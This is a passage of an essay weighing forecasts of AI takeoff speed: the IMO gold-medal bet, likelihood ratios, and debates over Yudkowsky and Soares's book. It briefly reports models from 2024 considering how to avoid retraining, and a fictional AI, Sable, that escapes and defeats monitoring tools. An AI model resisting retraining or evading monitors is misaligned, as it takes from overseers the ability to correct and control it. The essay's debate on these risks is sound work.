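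Before the 2025 contest, he tightened the rules in a long comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language but would get no partial credit. It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems.

No AI had reached a gold-medal score before that contest, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had done so. The model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet and wrote out its proofs, according to the company's description quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). Google also reached gold that month, and Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true.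 OpenAI's model failed on problem six, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, so its gold did not also contradict the 4% forecast.

### How much one gold medal should count

A likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave an outcome divided by the probability another forecaster gave it. Multiplying the earlier odds between the two forecasters by this ratio gives the new odds.

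| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Ratio, Yudkowsky to Christiano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold in at least one year | 8% | 16% | 2 |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 0.91 |

Someone who had trusted both men equally should therefore favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or 67%. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only 1.1.

Even doubling the weight on Yudkowsky's view is probably too much. One reader objected that neither man had studied the question for long, and suggested a factor of about 1.05, which would move someone from 50% to 51%. Christiano agreed that it would be unreasonable to tell everyone to double Yudkowsky's weight. Yudkowsky had also picked the Christiano forecast he most disagreed with, which created a selection effect. And a commenter who gave gold a 30% chance, which he called just an intuition, beat Yudkowsky by nearly the same ratio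 (30/16, or about 1.9) as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. People could do well on the bet by being optimistic about mathematical AI for reasons unrelated to takeoff.

Christiano had warned of this. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields.

He nevertheless said that gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Those changes imply likelihood ratios of about 2.3 and 2. To be consistent, he should also have lowered the first figure slightly if no AI had won:

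(0.30 − 0.08 × 0.50) ÷ 0.92 ≈ 28%

His reason for so large a rise was that gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit takeoff, rather than slow, smooth scaling. The actual result only partly supports this. According to Sequoia Capital, three people at OpenAI produced it in a two-month sprint, which suggests that a little concentrated effort had been missing. But they used general-purpose training methods, so the result also came partly from the broad progress of language models.

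The 50% was a guess in 2022 about how he would react, and it would be wrong to quote it as his view today. His comment before the 2025 contest is firmer evidence of a change, specifically about the speed of progress. He wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, meaning he had given progress that fast only about a one-in-ten chance.

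In 2025, a reader who went back to part of the transcript of the 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky thought Christiano looked mildly better overall, mainly because he had predicted more investment and revenue before AGI. The same reader thought Yudkowsky had made the better forecast about AI and the math olympiad.

### Shlegeris and Kokotajlo

Shlegeris has changed his mind about takeoff more explicitly than anyone else here. In his 2025 review of the book, he recalled arguing about five years earlier that superintelligence would arrive in a world much like the present one. He began to change his mind around 2020, before most of the measurements of AI progress existed, and now expects powerful AI to be in use for some time before superintelligence arrives. He finds fairly incremental safety measures much more promising than a halt, which fits his new view. But that preference also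 depends on his optimism about the intervening years, and someone could agree with him about takeoff without sharing that optimism.

Kokotajlo has become more confident that takeoff will be fast. Soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, he wrote that he still expected takeoff to be fast by Christiano's test, and that recent progress made this look more likely because superintelligence now seemed closer. By that test, takeoff is slow only if weaker AI is at work in the economy long enough to double world output over four years.

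If superintelligence sets off the first one-year doubling at the start of 2030, output would have to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029 for the takeoff to count as slow. If output grew by 3% in each of the first two years, it would have to grow by 37% in each of the next two. So if superintelligence is only a few years away, a takeoff can easily count as fast without any jump in capability.

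*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, describes such a takeoff. Collier cites it as a relatively extreme view in which competing AIs still become more capable and power-seeking gradually, over years, giving people plenty of chances to catch them. Harms cites it as an extrapolation of predictable trends that ends in an intelligence explosion and human extinction. Both descriptions fit the version of the story that ends badly. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the concepts he wishes people would rely on less, because their meaning is so unclear.

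### The charge that MIRI does not update

Collier accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of being "persistently unable to update their priors". Her best evidence is that Yudkowsky still expects AI to have alien values, even though his view of how developers make it has changed. In 2006, he expected programmers to write AI by hand and concluded that it would end up with alien values. The second chapter of his book with Soares argues that AI will have strange, alien values because developers grow it through training and can't write values into it by hand.

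This is a good objection to the way the book uses evidence. If someone would have been equally sure of disaster however people built AI, learning how they built it should not make that person surer. The training process might explain how disaster would come about, but it would not be evidence that disaster is coming.

Harms goes through the book's main claims and finds that at least the first four hold at any speed of takeoff. These include the claims that AI minds are alien and that almost any AI will want power.

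Collier, who had criticized the book, made the clearest retraction in this exchange. In her answer to Harms, she withdrew her claim that the book's whole case depends on an intelligence explosion, because she now considered it inaccurate. She still thinks the book's story requires a radical discontinuity. In that story, a company leaves an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and Sable works out how to escape.

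One of the book's defenders replied that she had several details wrong. The book mentions real models from 2024 that had already considered how to avoid retraining, and he compared the three technical advances behind Sable to those separating one generation of GPT models from the next. Another reader thought her objection still held after these corrections, because Sable also develops a new way of thinking overnight that both makes it more capable and defeats the company's monitoring tools. That is a threshold effect, and the story would be less alarming if the two changes had come months apart.

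Collier then clarified that she mainly objected to the certainty of the book's claim that no current plan can work. She thinks gradual progress makes it quite possible that people will be fine. She would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance of extinction was unacceptably high.

Taken literally, her charge is wrong, because Yudkowsky has revised his views on neural networks and on how quickly AI would pass through the human range, and MIRI has changed what it does. The narrower complaint, that none of these revisions made Yudkowsky and Soares less sure of disaster, is harder to answer. More years with near-human AI should have been at least mildly good news. They could reply that bad news, such as the race between companies or slow progress on alignment, outweighed it, but readers can't judge that without knowing how much weight they gave to each.

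Other people's memories are a poor guide to who has changed their mind. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a critic quoted Collier's review and added his own recollections of Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and another MIRI employee between about 2016 and 2018. In January 2026, after finding the old comments, he warned readers that he had misremembered important details.

### Continuous, fast and still divided

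The two camps are closer on the shape of progress than they were in 2008. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* discusses a claim that arguments about AI risk have shifted away from an ultra-fast explosion inside a single system. Harms sees no conflict between an intelligence explosion and predictable, continuous progress. On the other side, one researcher expects what he calls a slower takeoff, lasting six months to a few years, which Bostrom would have classed as moderate. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, it will make three to five years of progress in one year. He puts the chance of a much larger explosion at 10–20%.

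Some researchers still expect a different kind of AI to replace language models and improve suddenly, so they take little reassurance from how smoothly language models have improved. Another defender of the fast view admitted that the smooth progress so far had mildly surprised him, but said sudden progress was always supposed to begin when AI could do AI research. He was willing to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would fail.

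Views on policy have converged much less. MacAskill calls massive acceleration the key challenge and wants mechanisms to slow it when it comes. But he is unsure whether slowing AI down now would help, and leans slightly towards speeding it up. He argues that an intelligence explosion that started earlier would be more drawn out, because a shortage of computing power would hold it back, and that society would recognise what is happening sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares also take rapid acceleration seriously, but they want to stop AI development at once. They disagree with MacAskill far more about the danger than about the acceleration, since he puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1–10% and they consider disaster nearly certain.

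Rob Bensinger of MIRI at first thought MacAskill was broadly content with the way things were going, partly because he associated MacAskill with his earlier, less worried views. After Shlegeris corrected him, Bensinger concluded that MacAskill probably agreed with much of what MIRI cares about most, including that governments should monitor computing power and that a slowdown or halt would be good in principle. They still disagreed about whether to begin one now.

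Amodei is the clearest recent example of someone whose views on the speed of AI progress and on policy changed together. In September 2026, he asked the industry to slow down, partly because of faster progress.
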